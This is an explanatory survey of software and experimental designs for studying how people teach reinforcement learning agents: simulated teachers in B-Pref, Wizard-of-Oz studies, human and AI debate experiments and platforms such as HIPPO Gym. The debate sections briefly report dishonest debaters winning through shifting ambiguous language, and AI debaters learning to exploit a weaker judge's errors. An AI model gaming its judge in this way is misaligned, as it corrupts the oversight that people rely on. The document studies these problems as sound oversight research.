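# Test environments for experiments with people who give feedback to reinforcement learning agents

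## How people teach learning agents, and what an experiment on them requires

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program, called an agent, to choose actions that earn a high total reward over time. Usually a programmer writes the rule that determines the reward. For many tasks nobody can write a good rule, so the agent learns from people who rate its behaviour, compare two attempts, correct a mistake or demonstrate the task. A test environment is software that gives participants an agent to teach and a task to teach it, and records their interactions. Researchers use it to study how people teach and how well agents learn from them, and to let others repeat the experiment.

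### One small game

Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake*, a practice game for RL software, is simple enough to illustrate the basic terms of RL. The agent crosses a four-by-four board from the top left corner to the goal at the bottom right. Four squares are holes. The state is the agent's position, a number from 0 to 15, and the actions are left, down, right and up. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other move, including a fall into a hole. An episode, meaning one attempt, ends at the goal, in a hole or after 100 moves. A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state.

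The ice is slippery, so an action moves the player in the intended direction only one time in three; otherwise the player slides to one side or the other. The square just below the start has a hole on its right, and a player who presses "down" there has a one in three chance of sliding into it. The best action on that square is "left", into the edge of the board, because the player can then only stay put or slide up or down. A person who saw the agent do this for the first time would probably mark it as a mistake.

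The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance*, Taylor, Nissen and colleagues (2021) write this with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so a reward k moves away is multiplied by γ^k. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.9 if it is ten moves away and about 0.6 if it is fifty moves away.

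An agent that starts by moving at random receives zero reward until it happens to reach the goal, which can take a very long time in larger tasks. One reason to use a human teacher is to shorten this search. Taylor and colleagues cite their earlier work in simulated soccer, where three minutes of human guidance saved seven hours of learning. The other reason is that some goals are hard to write as a formula over the robot's sensors, even though people know a good result when they see one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. With about an hour of human feedback, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

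### Five ways to teach

A feedback type is the form in which a person teaches an agent. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023), a platform for collecting several kinds of feedback, covers five types, all of which a person can give in Frozen Lake. A person gives a rating by watching one crossing and scoring it, for example three out of ten, and a comparison by picking the better of two crossings. To give a correction, the person goes back to a move where the agent pressed "down" beside a hole and replaces it with "left". To give a demonstration, the person crosses the lake using the keyboard. A description is about features of the task rather than a particular attempt, as when the person marks every square next to a hole as dangerous.

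The choice among these kinds of feedback depends on the task and the teacher's patience. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), which presents software for choosing what to ask people, describes their drawbacks. Demonstrations are hard to give when a robot has many joints, and pushing a robot's arm into the right place can be dangerous. Ratings take more mental effort than comparisons. Comparisons are easy for the teacher, but each answer to "A or B?" carries at most one bit of information.

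*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that enough comparisons can rule out candidate reward functions that demonstrations and corrections cannot. A demonstration only establishes that the path shown is at least as good as other paths from the same starting state, and a correction only ranks the improved path against the agent's own path from the same start. A comparison can rank any two paths, wherever they begin. However, each answer provides only one bit of information, so it is difficult to collect enough comparisons.

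Each of these types of feedback can be treated as a choice from a set of options. Someone giving a rating chooses a number from a scale, someone comparing chooses one of two clips, and someone demonstrating chooses one path from all those the task allows. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats six types this way, the sixth being a preference between two descriptions. Every answer is then evidence about the reward function the person has in mind, and a single learner can in principle use them all.

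### From comparisons to a reward model

Many tasks take an agent thousands of hours of practice, which is too much for a person to watch. Most of this work therefore uses a reward model, a learned function that predicts how good people would judge behaviour to be. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, three processes run at the same time. The agent practises the task and learns, by ordinary RL, to earn as much predicted reward as it can. The software cuts short segments from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long in these experiments, and shows them to a person in pairs to compare. The software also fits the reward model to all the answers so far, and the agent learns from the updated predictions. The people in the experiments gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did.

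Fitting the answers requires a link between rewards and choices, and the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, supplies it. Let R(A) be the reward that the model predicts for segment A, added up over the steps of the segment, and R(B) the same for segment B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 0.5. If R(A) is larger by 2, exp(−2) is about 0.135, and the probability is 1/1.135, or 0.88. A difference of 4 gives 0.98. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' points to calculate the chance that one beats the other.

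Training uses the formula to infer rewards from choices. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.88. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice, which is 0.13 if the person chose A and 2.13 if they chose B. Training then adjusts R to make the total penalty over all answers small, and a surprising answer changes the model much more than an expected one. When a person calls two segments equally good, Christiano and colleagues count the answer as half a choice for each. They leave out pairs that the person cannot compare.

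The formula uses only the difference between rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every segment changes no predictions, so comparing the raw numbers from two participants' reward models is not very informative until they are rescaled. The formula also predicts almost no errors when the difference is large, but people sometimes press the wrong key on even the easiest pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This lowers the 0.88 to 0.84 and limits all predictions to a maximum of 0.95.

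A query is one question to a person, such as which of two segments is better. In active querying, the learner chooses its next query, usually the one whose answer it estimates will be most informative.

### What a test environment contains

An experiment on how people teach learning agents needs seven things: a task, an agent, a rule for choosing what to show, an interface for the participant, a translator from clicks to training data, a log, and a means of recruitment. In Frozen Lake, for example, the agent acts in the task and produces a set of stored crossings. The rule picks two of these, at random or by active querying, and the interface plays them side by side in the participant's browser. When the participant clicks on the left one, the translator looks up which crossing that was and stores the answer in a form a reward model can use, such as "crossing 212 over crossing 87". The log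 keeps this answer with the time, an anonymous participant number and the crossings themselves. Recruitment includes finding participants, giving them a consent form and perhaps paying them through a crowdwork site such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

An experiment can study any of these parts. *CRED* (2026) studied the choosing rule. Under three conditions in random order, 25 people from a university campus picked the better of two robot trajectories, six times per task. The experimenters stopped at three conditions because more would have tired the participants. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) varied the interface. In a virtual-reality task with a robot, 23 people gave feedback whenever they wished and 21 gave it when the system prompted them. The experimenters excluded another four people who gave no feedback during the whole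 session. A log that stored only the feedback, and not who was present, would have contained no record of those four.

### Why the human side has no standard

The task is the part of the experiment that researchers have standardised. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) introduced a collection of tasks that all respond to the same few commands, and Gymnasium is its maintained successor. "Reset" starts an episode and returns the first observation. "Step" takes one action and returns the new observation, the reward, two flags for whether the episode has ended or run out of time, and some extra information. "Render" draws the scene. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain in *Gymnasium* (2024) that the shared interface lets researchers combine many training algorithms with many tasks. By convention, a task gets a new version number whenever its behaviour changes, so that nobody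 compares results from different versions as if the task were the same.

Brockman and colleagues specified the task but not the agent, so that researchers could write agents however they liked. Their design has no role for a human teacher. In Gymnasium, the task's own code gives the reward at the same instant as the action, although Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* likens RL to training a pet with treats. The commands listed in Farama Foundation's *Env* include none for showing a person two segments, waiting for an answer, or linking a late answer to the earlier moment it concerns. The closest is a function in Farama Foundation's *Utils* that lets a person play a task from the keyboard. A researcher could save this play as a demonstration, but the function doesn't help with the other four feedback types.

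Gym provided the tasks for the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, but not the display of paired clips, the database of judgments or the instructions for the contractors who judged the clips. The contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query. A program can simulate many steps in one second, so the learning had to continue without waiting for their answers.

Online experiments also take extra work because web browsers run JavaScript while most learning code is in Python. Carvalho, Goddla and colleagues (2025) point out in *NiceWebRL* that each new task therefore needs its own setup to connect a server and a web page. Psychologists have had good software for online experiments for years, but *SHARPIE* (2026), which describes a platform for experiments with people and RL agents, notes that this software doesn't support artificial agents. Machine-learning researchers,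 as Taylor and colleagues remark, seldom have much experience with human participants. McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) write in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* that the resulting infrastructure is "rebuilt from scratch for each study". Everyone who makes this complaint is also promoting a platform, so some exaggeration is likely, but anyone can verify the gap in the Gymnasium interface.

### A name and three views

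The subject takes its name from Metz and colleagues, who in 2023 pointed to recent efforts to provide "testing environments" for experiments with people. They named HIPPO Gym, a web platform on which people teach reinforcement learning agents, and APReL, which supports active querying. They judged the feedback types and interfaces of both too simple. The term is still loose enough to cover tools as different as HIPPO Gym, which mainly puts a person in front of a game, and APReL, which mainly calculates what to ask.

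Researchers disagree about how much of the live exchange between person and agent an experiment needs. Some think one side can be simulated. A program can answer the agent's queries in place of a person, as in *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, or people can interact with an agent that only appears to learn. Taylor and colleagues want participants to teach an agent that learns from them during the session, because it is unclear how closely automated teachers resemble people. Metz and colleagues prefer to have people judge recorded behaviour once and to store their feedback in a standard form that others can share.

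An experiment can use both simulated and human feedback. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) warns against relying on simulated feedback alone, and adds a study in which eight people rated a fixed set of segments and agents were then trained on those ratings. On simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues (2017) compared agents that learned from 700 answers by a human rater with agents that learned from 350, 700 or 1,400 answers by a program with access to the true reward.

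## The view that one side of the exchange can be simulated

When a person teaches an agent and the agent learns a bad policy, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the learning algorithm, the person's answers, or the way the two reacted to each other. Some researchers avoid this problem by replacing one side with something they control. To study the learner on its own, they replace the person with a program called a simulated teacher. To study the teacher, they have a person play the agent.

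### How a program stands in for the teacher

The simulated teachers in *B-Pref* answer comparisons. The benchmark has four tasks, two in which a simulated robot walks and two in which a robot arm presses a button or sweeps an object into place. Programmers have already written a reward function for each task. The agent never receives these rewards, but the teacher program does, so it can add up the rewards in two segments and see which segment is better. Christiano and colleagues had used a program like this that was always right. People make errors, so the *B-Pref* program goes through four steps that make its answers less perfect:

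1. If neither segment's total reward reaches a threshold, δ_skip, the program declines to answer.
2. If the two totals differ by less than another threshold, δ_equal, it calls the segments equally good.
3. Otherwise it picks a winner at random, with odds that favour the better segment.
4. With probability ε, it then reverses its pick.

The odds in step 3 come from the Bradley-Terry formula, with two additions, β and γ:

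P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

R(A) = r(H) + γ·r(H−1) + γ²·r(H−2) + … + γ^(H−1)·r(1)

Here r(1) to r(H) are the true rewards at the H steps of segment A. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly a difference in reward affects the choice. At β = 0 the program chooses either segment with equal probability, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the one with the higher reward.

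Suppose two segments have total rewards of 10 and 9, and γ is 1, so that every step counts equally. With β at 1, the program picks the better segment with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73. With β at 5 the probability is 0.99, and with β at 0.1 it is only 0.52. If β is 1 and there is also a 10% mistake rate, the final answer is right when the program picks the better segment and leaves the answer alone, or picks the worse one and reverses it. This has probability 0.731 × 0.9 + 0.269 × 0.1, or 0.685, so nearly a third of the answers to this query will be wrong.

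Low rationality causes errors mainly on pairs with similar totals. If the totals were 20 and 9, a program with β = 1 would almost never choose wrongly. Reversals affect easy and hard pairs alike, so with ε = 0.1 even the easiest pair is judged correctly only 90% of the time. This produces more errors than the 10% of random answers that Christiano and colleagues allowed for, because a random answer is right half the time.

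The factor γ makes the program give later steps more weight, on the theory that people remember the end of a clip best. In the walking tasks, a segment has 50 steps. With γ at 0.9, the last step counts in full, the step seven before it counts about half, and the first step counts less than 1%. The last ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight. The program will therefore rate a robot that stumbles at the start and then walks well almost as highly as one that never stumbles.

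A reward of 3 may be large in one task and trivial in another, so *B-Pref* sets the thresholds for skips and ties at a tenth of what the agent's average segment currently earns. If that average is 30, the program skips the question when both segments earn less than 3, and it records a tie when their rewards are less than 3 apart. Both thresholds rise as the agent improves.

β has no such adjustment, which is a weakness. If a programmer multiplied every reward in a task by ten, the totals of 10 and 9 would become 100 and 90, and a program with β at 1 would choose wrongly about once in 22,000 queries instead of about once in four. The same setting can therefore describe a careless teacher in one task and a nearly perfect one in another. It is still fair to compare two algorithms on the same task, but much less fair to compare an algorithm's robustness across tasks.

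The standard tests use six teachers. Five of them each differ from the perfect judge in one setting, but the software also allows settings to be combined, as in the example with the 10% mistake rate.

| Simulated teacher | Setting changed | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none | always picks the segment with more reward |
| Stoc | β = 1 | errs mostly on close pairs |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | reverses one answer in ten, however easy the pair |
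| Skip | δ_skip above 0 | gives no answer when both segments are poor |
| Equal | δ_equal above 0 | calls close pairs a tie |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | judges mostly by the end of the segment |

### What researchers gain from a simulated teacher

The most obvious gain from simulation is the amount of data, because a program answers immediately. The largest budget in *B-Pref* is 20,000 queries for one agent. At three to five seconds per answer, the speed of the contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues, a person would need 17 to 28 hours of uninterrupted clicking to answer them all. Because RL results vary a lot from run to run, *B-Pref* trains ten agents for each condition. At the full budget, that would take a person 170 to 280 hours for just one algorithm, one task and one kind of teacher.

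With a simulated teacher, researchers can also repeat an experiment exactly. Another laboratory that uses the same settings and random seed gets the same teacher, while a human participant who comes back the next week has already had practice. *RIME* (2024), a later method for learning from unreliable comparisons, reuses the definitions of the Oracle, Equal and Mistake teachers and the original tie threshold.

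Simulating the teacher lets experimenters control the type of error, and this benefit is the hardest to get any other way. People are careless, short-sighted and undecided all at once, so an experimenter can't isolate the effect of any one of these traits. *B-Pref* tested two algorithms, PEBBLE and a version of Christiano and colleagues' method. Both did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, and both often did badly with the two teachers that give wrong answers, Stoc and Mistake. Training the reward model to expect some random answers, as Christiano and colleagues had done, barely helped. In the four-legged robot task, agents learned more from the teachers that skipped queries or declared ties than from the Oracle, which always gave a correct answer. This suggests that a "no difference" button is worth including in a feedback interface.

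Simulated teachers are also good for finding bugs. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) presents a set of tiny tasks that work like unit tests, the short checks that programmers run on one piece of software at a time. Each task is as simple as possible and tests one ability or one known fault, and together they cover a wide range. In the Branching task, the agent makes ten choices between two options, and only one sequence earns any reward. An agent that moves at random finds it about once in 1,024 attempts. Algorithms that learned from demonstrations could copy the sequence, but the method of Christiano and colleagues did worse, because a teacher who only compares segments can't reward the right sequence until the agent has found it by chance.

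Another task, InitShift, favours comparisons. The demonstrator starts at the root of a small tree of choices and always walks to the best leaf. The learner starts on a different branch, from which it can't reach that leaf, so the demonstrations give no information about the choice it faces. Only the method that learned from comparisons succeeded, because it could collect feedback on the paths the learner took.

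The most instructive case is EarlyTerm, in which an agent can either keep moving between two states or end the episode. Every step earns +1 in one version and −1 in the other, so the agent should continue in the first and stop in the second. Freire and colleagues tested an implementation of the method of Christiano and colleagues, and its performance ranged from perfect to no better than chance, depending on the random seed. The software asked the teacher to compare only segments of equal length, which all have the same total reward in this task, so the answers carried no information and the reward model kept its random starting values. If the teacher had been a person, the experimenters might well have concluded that the person was confused, but they knew that their simulated teacher was correct and so could only suspect the software.

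Freire and colleagues also suspected that the method's way of choosing queries could keep the teacher from correcting some of the reward model's errors. The agent draws its queries from its own behaviour, so if the reward model mistakenly scores a state low, the agent avoids that state and the teacher never sees it. They tried three remedies, with 15 runs of each on every task. The most reliable was to have the agent act at random one time in ten while it produced segments for comparison. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar states helped in Branching but did badly in two tasks with large state spaces, probably because the agent explored too much. Few laboratories would use participants' time to test three tentative ideas in this way.

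Taylor and colleagues are unsure how far results from experiments with programmed teachers carry over to people, but they accept much of this view. They write that such experiments are "excellent for producing statistical significance", since a program can teach indefinitely, and that the results apply wherever the real teacher will also be a program.

Simulated teachers need a reward function, but researchers ask people for feedback mainly because some tasks don't have one. So researchers can use simulated teachers only in tasks that don't strictly need a teacher, and the feedback never reflects misread instructions or a preference that the reward function leaves out. More data doesn't remove this limit, which makes failures with simulated teachers more informative than successes. If an algorithm can't learn from thousands of correct answers, there is little reason to recruit people to teach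 it, but an algorithm that can may still fail with human teachers.

### Why a person might play the agent

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) proposed putting people in the agents' place so that experiments could start at once. They worried less about learning algorithms than about the people who supply the answers, who have biases, limited knowledge and limited patience. Most experiments at the time used video games, simple robots or grid worlds, but Irving and Askell argued that problems with human answers may appear only in more realistic settings, such as a conversation about a question of values. A person who judges reliably whether a robot has done a backflip may judge badly whether a policy is fair. In 2019 no machine could hold such a conversation well enough for an experiment. If researchers waited for one, they would learn about these problems only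 when the systems that depend on human answers already existed.

Irving and Askell's main example was debate, in which two agents argue for different answers to a question and a human judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. The verdict is a form of comparison feedback, with two arguments in place of two segments, and training would reward the winning agent. This is only a good idea if true arguments tend to win, which they thought depends on the judge. A judge who corrects a bias once somebody points it out would make debates more honest over time, while a judge who enjoys having the bias confirmed would train the agents to exploit it. Nobody knew which kind of judge ordinary people would be, but researchers could begin to find out by running debates with two human debaters and a human judge.

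Irving and Askell had already run an informal test in which two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was, in front of a judge who couldn't see it. One of them had to lie. Each could draw rectangles on the hidden image to support a claim, and at the end each could reveal a single pixel. The honest player usually won, by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller regions. Irving and Askell didn't trust the result, because a judge could beat a human liar by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. The honest player would only have to describe the picture, while the liar would have to invent details, which an AI might do just as fast.

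In another trial, experts in theoretical computer science debated in front of a layperson, who sided with the dishonest expert. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert didn't notice. In a second debate, Irving and Askell let the judges ask questions throughout, and all of them identified the honest expert. Two debates are too few to generalize about judges, but they exposed a flaw in the procedure without any machine learning.

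Irving and Askell list several weaknesses of human stand-ins. The judge matters most when the debaters are as good as they can be, so the debaters need training, and a change of task may require new debaters. Experts may also lie poorly because they lack practice or dislike lying. Honest debaters would then win for a reason that doesn't apply to machines, and the experiment would make debate look safer than it is. Irving and Askell reply that people will stay much the same as algorithms change, so at least some of what researchers learn from the experiments should last. They also expect comparisons between forms of debate to hold up better than a finding that debate works.

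### The Wizard of Oz, from a distance

In a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, participants use what seems to be an automatic system while a hidden person, the wizard, controls it. Researchers in human-computer interaction have long used this method to see how people would behave with technology that nobody has built yet. Irving and Askell's debates are an open version, in which the judge knows that the debaters are human. Secrecy matters more in studies of how people teach machines, because people may speak differently to a machine than to another adult.

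Knierim, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, wanted an agent that learns from a teacher's prosody (the way something is said, including its pitch, loudness and rhythm) as well as from the words. To design one, they needed recordings of people teaching an agent that reacts to prosody, but no such agent existed. They couldn't use an agent that ignores prosody, because teachers adapt to their pupil. In early pilots in which the agent followed a fixed path, the teachers used less prosody, which fits the idea that people stop making the effort when it has no effect.

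Twenty-eight people took part over the internet in 14 pairs, each with a teacher and a wizard. The teacher saw a small board on which a robot had to pick up a nut and bring it to a squirrel while avoiding three bombs. The teacher could say only "yes" and "no", in the tone one would use with a two-year-old, and believed that the robot was listening. The wizard heard the teacher's voice live and steered the robot with the arrow keys, but saw only an empty grid and didn't know the task. The wizard therefore had to work out the goal from the feedback, as a learning agent would. If the wizard pressed nothing during a time step, the robot moved at random. Knierim and colleagues set the step at 1.25 seconds, which was long enough to cover the average network delay but short enough to keep participants from getting bored.

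Thirteen of the 14 teachers said "no" with significantly more loudness and energy than "yes". The evidence is weak for the more ambitious hypothesis that tone reveals how good a move was. Loudness was related to the quality of the moves in only three teachers, and in one of them the relation was the opposite of the one predicted. There was no significant relation across the whole group.

Knierim and colleagues then gave the recordings to TAMER, an algorithm that learns to predict a teacher's feedback. With tone included, TAMER learned significantly better policies for three of the four teachers. They used only four sessions because the software had skipped time stamps in the logs of the other ten. A larger study would have to confirm the benefit.

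A human wizard also learns much faster than most machines. The wizard already knows what "no" means and may avoid a whole area after hearing it once. An RL agent that begins with random moves could need hundreds of corrections, and its teacher might grow bored or angry in a way that no teacher would in a 30-minute session with a human wizard. The recordings are therefore good evidence of how people speak to a quick pupil, but weaker evidence of how they would speak to existing agents.

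### What the UK's AI Security Institute asks for

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has since taken up the case for studying the human side. It wants to know how to train a model on human judgments when the judges have less knowledge of the task than the model. AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* credits Irving and Askell as its inspiration and calls for experiments on the judges. These would test whether training improves if confident answers count for more, if several people pool their answers, or if they discuss them first. They would also examine how long a judge should spend on each answer, given that slower judging produces less training data, and whether people with a weaker AI as an assistant ignore it or follow it blindly. In 2025 the fund connected with the agenda awarded grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and AISI invites applications from cognitive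 scientists as well as computer scientists.

In its agenda, AISI also suggests that people should play the part of language models where the models can't yet carry out a method of supervision. One candidate is prover-estimator debate, a 2025 form of debate meant to stop a dishonest debater from hiding a flaw inside a long argument. The method existed only as theory when the agenda appeared.

Debate, another candidate, shows a limit of the method. In experiments in 2020, dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language and shifting its meaning later. The proposed remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of the opponent, who doesn't yet know where the argument is going. This is easy with a program, because a computer can store and restore its state, but a person can't forget what has just been said. AISI wants to know whether cross-examination works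 in human experiments, but warns that people can only approximate it.

### When machines can take the part themselves

Irving and Askell proposed using human debaters only until machines could take part in debates worth studying. Machines now can, so experimenters no longer need human debaters to study human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had two copies of GPT-4o argue about claims on COVID-19. The judges were 68 people, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on the disease and half of whom were sceptical of it. They could question either debater between rounds. Over 448 debates, their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. In another 448 sessions, a single AI adviser argued for an answer that was right about half the time, and accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Each session took about 11 minutes, so using two people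 in place of the AI debaters in every debate would have taken about 160 hours of their time, and they would have needed a working knowledge of the medical literature.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. They collected 507 human judgments across five experiments. Among people who read a single debate on their own, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Weaker AI models acting as judges showed no comparable gain in most settings.

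Experiments on this scale can begin to answer AISI's questions. When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' answers into group votes and gave confident judges more weight, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With equal votes, it reached 62.5%. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards.

Using language models as debaters removes some of the difficulties of using people. A model shows no visible embarrassment when it lies, and it writes a false argument about as quickly as a true one, so the 15-second trick would probably fail. But a model may still not argue fully for a false position. Carro and colleagues worried that models trained to be truthful would drift towards the same position and differ only in wording, so they instructed each debater to argue in line with an assigned general view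 of the topic. An experimenter who finds that truth wins still has to show that the debater arguing for the false position was really trying to win.

Language models can replace the hidden wizard as well. Fang, Bravo and colleagues (2024), in *On LLM Wizards*, used GPT-4 to play a persuasive chatbot that nobody had built yet. Such studies had always been small because a human wizard can hold only so many conversations. Since a language model may insult a participant or talk nonsense, Fang and colleagues first had it talk to another copy of GPT-4 playing the participant. They ran 131 conversations and checked them with automatic measures of toxicity, tone and repetition. The messages were polite, but some conversations went off track and the messages grew more alike over time. In their procedure, experimenters fix such faults before any human participants take part.

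Human stand-ins are therefore needed less. They are still useful when the agent needs an ability that no available system has, as in the study of tone of voice, or when researchers want to try a new procedure before putting in the work of programming it. For conversation, the 2019 argument now favours real agents, because human actors were only the best available way to get realistic exchanges.

However, the debaters in both experiments were frozen agents whose training had ended, so a participant's verdict didn't change how they argued in the next debate. Irving and Askell wanted to know how judges fare against debaters who have practised winning, and human debaters at least get some practice as they play. Carro and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which debaters did learn from the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit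 the judge's errors. Neither experiment with human judges could have detected this kind of exploitation, because the debaters didn't learn from their judges.

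## The view that people must be tested with an agent that learns from them

A person's feedback changes how a learning agent behaves, and the person then reacts to the new behavior. Researchers can't observe this exchange if they simulate the person or freeze the agent. Taylor and colleagues argue for experiments in which the agent learns from the participant's feedback during the session. They released HIPPO Gym so that researchers could run such experiments over the internet with hundreds of people.

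### What a programmed teacher leaves out

People differ in ways that affect their teaching. Taylor and colleagues had earlier found that people's gaming experience correlated with how they flew a drone by remote control. Other researchers compared three ways of teaching a robot from a keyboard and found that non-roboticists interacted with the robot differently from roboticists, which affected how well some of the algorithms worked. If researchers act as the teachers in their own study, the algorithm that does best with them might not do best with the public. Taylor and colleagues recommend recruiting people who vary in age, gender, education, gaming experience and opinion of AI.

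Human teachers also have limited patience. A simulated teacher answers its 20,000th query as carefully as its first, and hard questions take it no more effort than easy ones. Taylor and colleagues want experimenters to study how to keep people engaged, and to use the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, to measure how demanding people find the teaching.

Teachers also respond to the agent's progress. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) point out in *GUIDE* that people often change their standards during training. The learning algorithm COACH allows for this by treating feedback as a judgment of an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than what the agent usually does in the same state. Suppose that on one square of Frozen Lake, "left" leads to the goal in 80% of attempts and "down" in 40%. An agent that picks between them at random succeeds 60% of the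 time, so "left" has an advantage of 0.2 and the teacher praises it. Once the agent always goes left, it succeeds 80% of the time and the advantage of "left" falls to zero. The teacher may then stop praising the move, although it is as good as before.

TAMER, the algorithm that Knierim and colleagues used on their voice recordings, learns to predict the teacher's feedback. If the teacher's ratings of "left" fell from good to neutral, TAMER would lower its estimate for "left" too. An experiment with the programs in *B-Pref* could not reveal this weakness, because the rewards that those programs add up do not change during training.

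None of this proves that simulated teachers give wrong results. Taylor and colleagues, who have used simulated teachers in some of their own studies, think a method tuned with either simulated or human teachers will probably need changes before it works with the other kind. If the same algorithms did best with both, most researchers could keep using simulated teachers.

### The questions that Taylor and colleagues want answered

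One open question is when the agent should ask for help and when the teacher should volunteer it. The agent has better information about its own uncertainty, but the teacher understands the task. Either approach can fail. An agent in Frozen Lake that has wrongly settled on "down" beside a hole may have low uncertainty and so never ask. A teacher who volunteers advice may give it on moves that the agent was about to learn anyway.

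In principle, the student could calculate whether a question is worth asking from its own performance and uncertainty, the likely quality of the answer, and the effort needed to get it. An experimenter can set both the quality and the effort for a programmed teacher, but has to measure them for a person. Taylor and colleagues think deciding whether to ask is more important with human teachers, who give much less advice than programs do.

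Another question is which kind of help suits which task. Taylor and colleagues suspect that suggesting an action is most useful when the agent has many actions to choose from, and that good-or-bad feedback may be better when a person can't react fast enough to control the agent and the task itself seldom gives a reward. Most studies, including their own, show that some form of help speeds up learning, but don't investigate where it works or why.

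Their list also includes arrangements with more than one teacher or student. A student might choose among several teachers with different abilities and fees, or several students might have to agree on which of them gets to ask. Researchers also don't know which form of teaching people prefer, how best to explain to participants what feedback a particular algorithm needs, or how far an algorithm can make use of people's habits. In an earlier study, Taylor and colleagues found a pattern in how people arranged a series of lessons for an agent, and adjusted the algorithm to use it.

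A live experiment should therefore measure more than the agent's score. Taylor and colleagues also want to know how much advice the agent needed, how much strain advising put on the teacher, and whether a poor teacher did lasting damage. One theoretical result on lasting damage covers teachers who tell the agent what to do next. The best policy for the task stays the same as long as the advice eventually stops. The result doesn't establish how long the agent will need to recover from bad advice, and a participant might leave before the agent recovers.

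Taylor (2023) goes further in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, arguing that RL depends on people even when nobody gives feedback, because people choose the problem, define the reward and decide when an agent is ready for use. The kind of help should depend on what the helper knows. A pilot can demonstrate how to fly a plane, while a layperson may only be able to say which of two flights looked better. Taylor admits that such questions are hard to evaluate and harder to turn into benchmarks. One suggestion is to propose rules of thumb about which advice works when, then test them on a set of standard tasks.

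### How HIPPO Gym connects one person to one agent

HIPPO Gym has three components: a web page for the participant, a server that runs the task and the agent, and an optional set of cloud services. The page is static, so its files are the same for every experiment. Taylor's laboratory hosts it, and each participant's link specifies the project, the participant's ID and the server's address. When the page opens, the server sends it a list of buttons to display, so a researcher can redesign the interface without writing browser code.

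The page and the server communicate through a websocket, a connection that stays open so that either side can send a message at any time. Suppose a participant is demonstrating how to land a spacecraft in Lunar Lander, one of the Gym games, and presses the left arrow key:

1. The page sends the key press to the server as a short text message.
2. The server, a Python program, parses the message and passes "left" to the researcher's code.
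3. This code looks up the matching action and gives it to the game with the "step" command.
4. The game calculates the new position and draws a picture of it.
5. The server sends the picture back, and the page shows it to the participant.

When a participant watching an agent play Breakout clicks "good", the message takes the same route to the server. The researcher's code there passes it to the learning algorithm as feedback, while the agent keeps choosing its own actions. HIPPO Gym includes working examples of TAMER and COACH for Mountain Car, a game in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill.

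The third component is for larger studies. A pilot study can run on a computer on the researcher's desk. In a larger study, Amazon's cloud service starts a separate server for each participant while they read the consent form and fill in questionnaires. When the session ends, the system uploads the data to permanent storage and deletes the server. If a participant leaves early, the system deletes their server after a time limit, so the laboratory pays almost nothing when nobody is taking part.

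Participants can steer, fire, start, pause, end an attempt, change the speed of the game, and rate the agent's behaviour as good or bad. They can also click on a point in the picture, for example to mark a mistake. A bar can show how much of their limited feedback they have used, which would let an experimenter test whether people teach differently when feedback is scarce. The built-in inputs don't include comparisons of two clips. The 2021 version also didn't let participants rewind to judge an earlier move, although Taylor and colleagues planned to add this.

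HIPPO Gym handles tasks with one agent and gives each participant a separate server. It therefore suits the basic case of one teacher and one student, but not experiments in which several teachers share a student or several students share a teacher. Tasks with continuous actions, such as setting the force on a joint, need extra configuration.

### How SHARPIE handles several people and agents

SHARPIE, a platform from three Dutch universities, lets several people and several agents take part in the same task. The first version of the paper *SHARPIE*, from January 2025, lists eight intended uses. In one, an agent controls how much water a dam releases, and the dam's operators and the residents of two villages have to agree on a policy.

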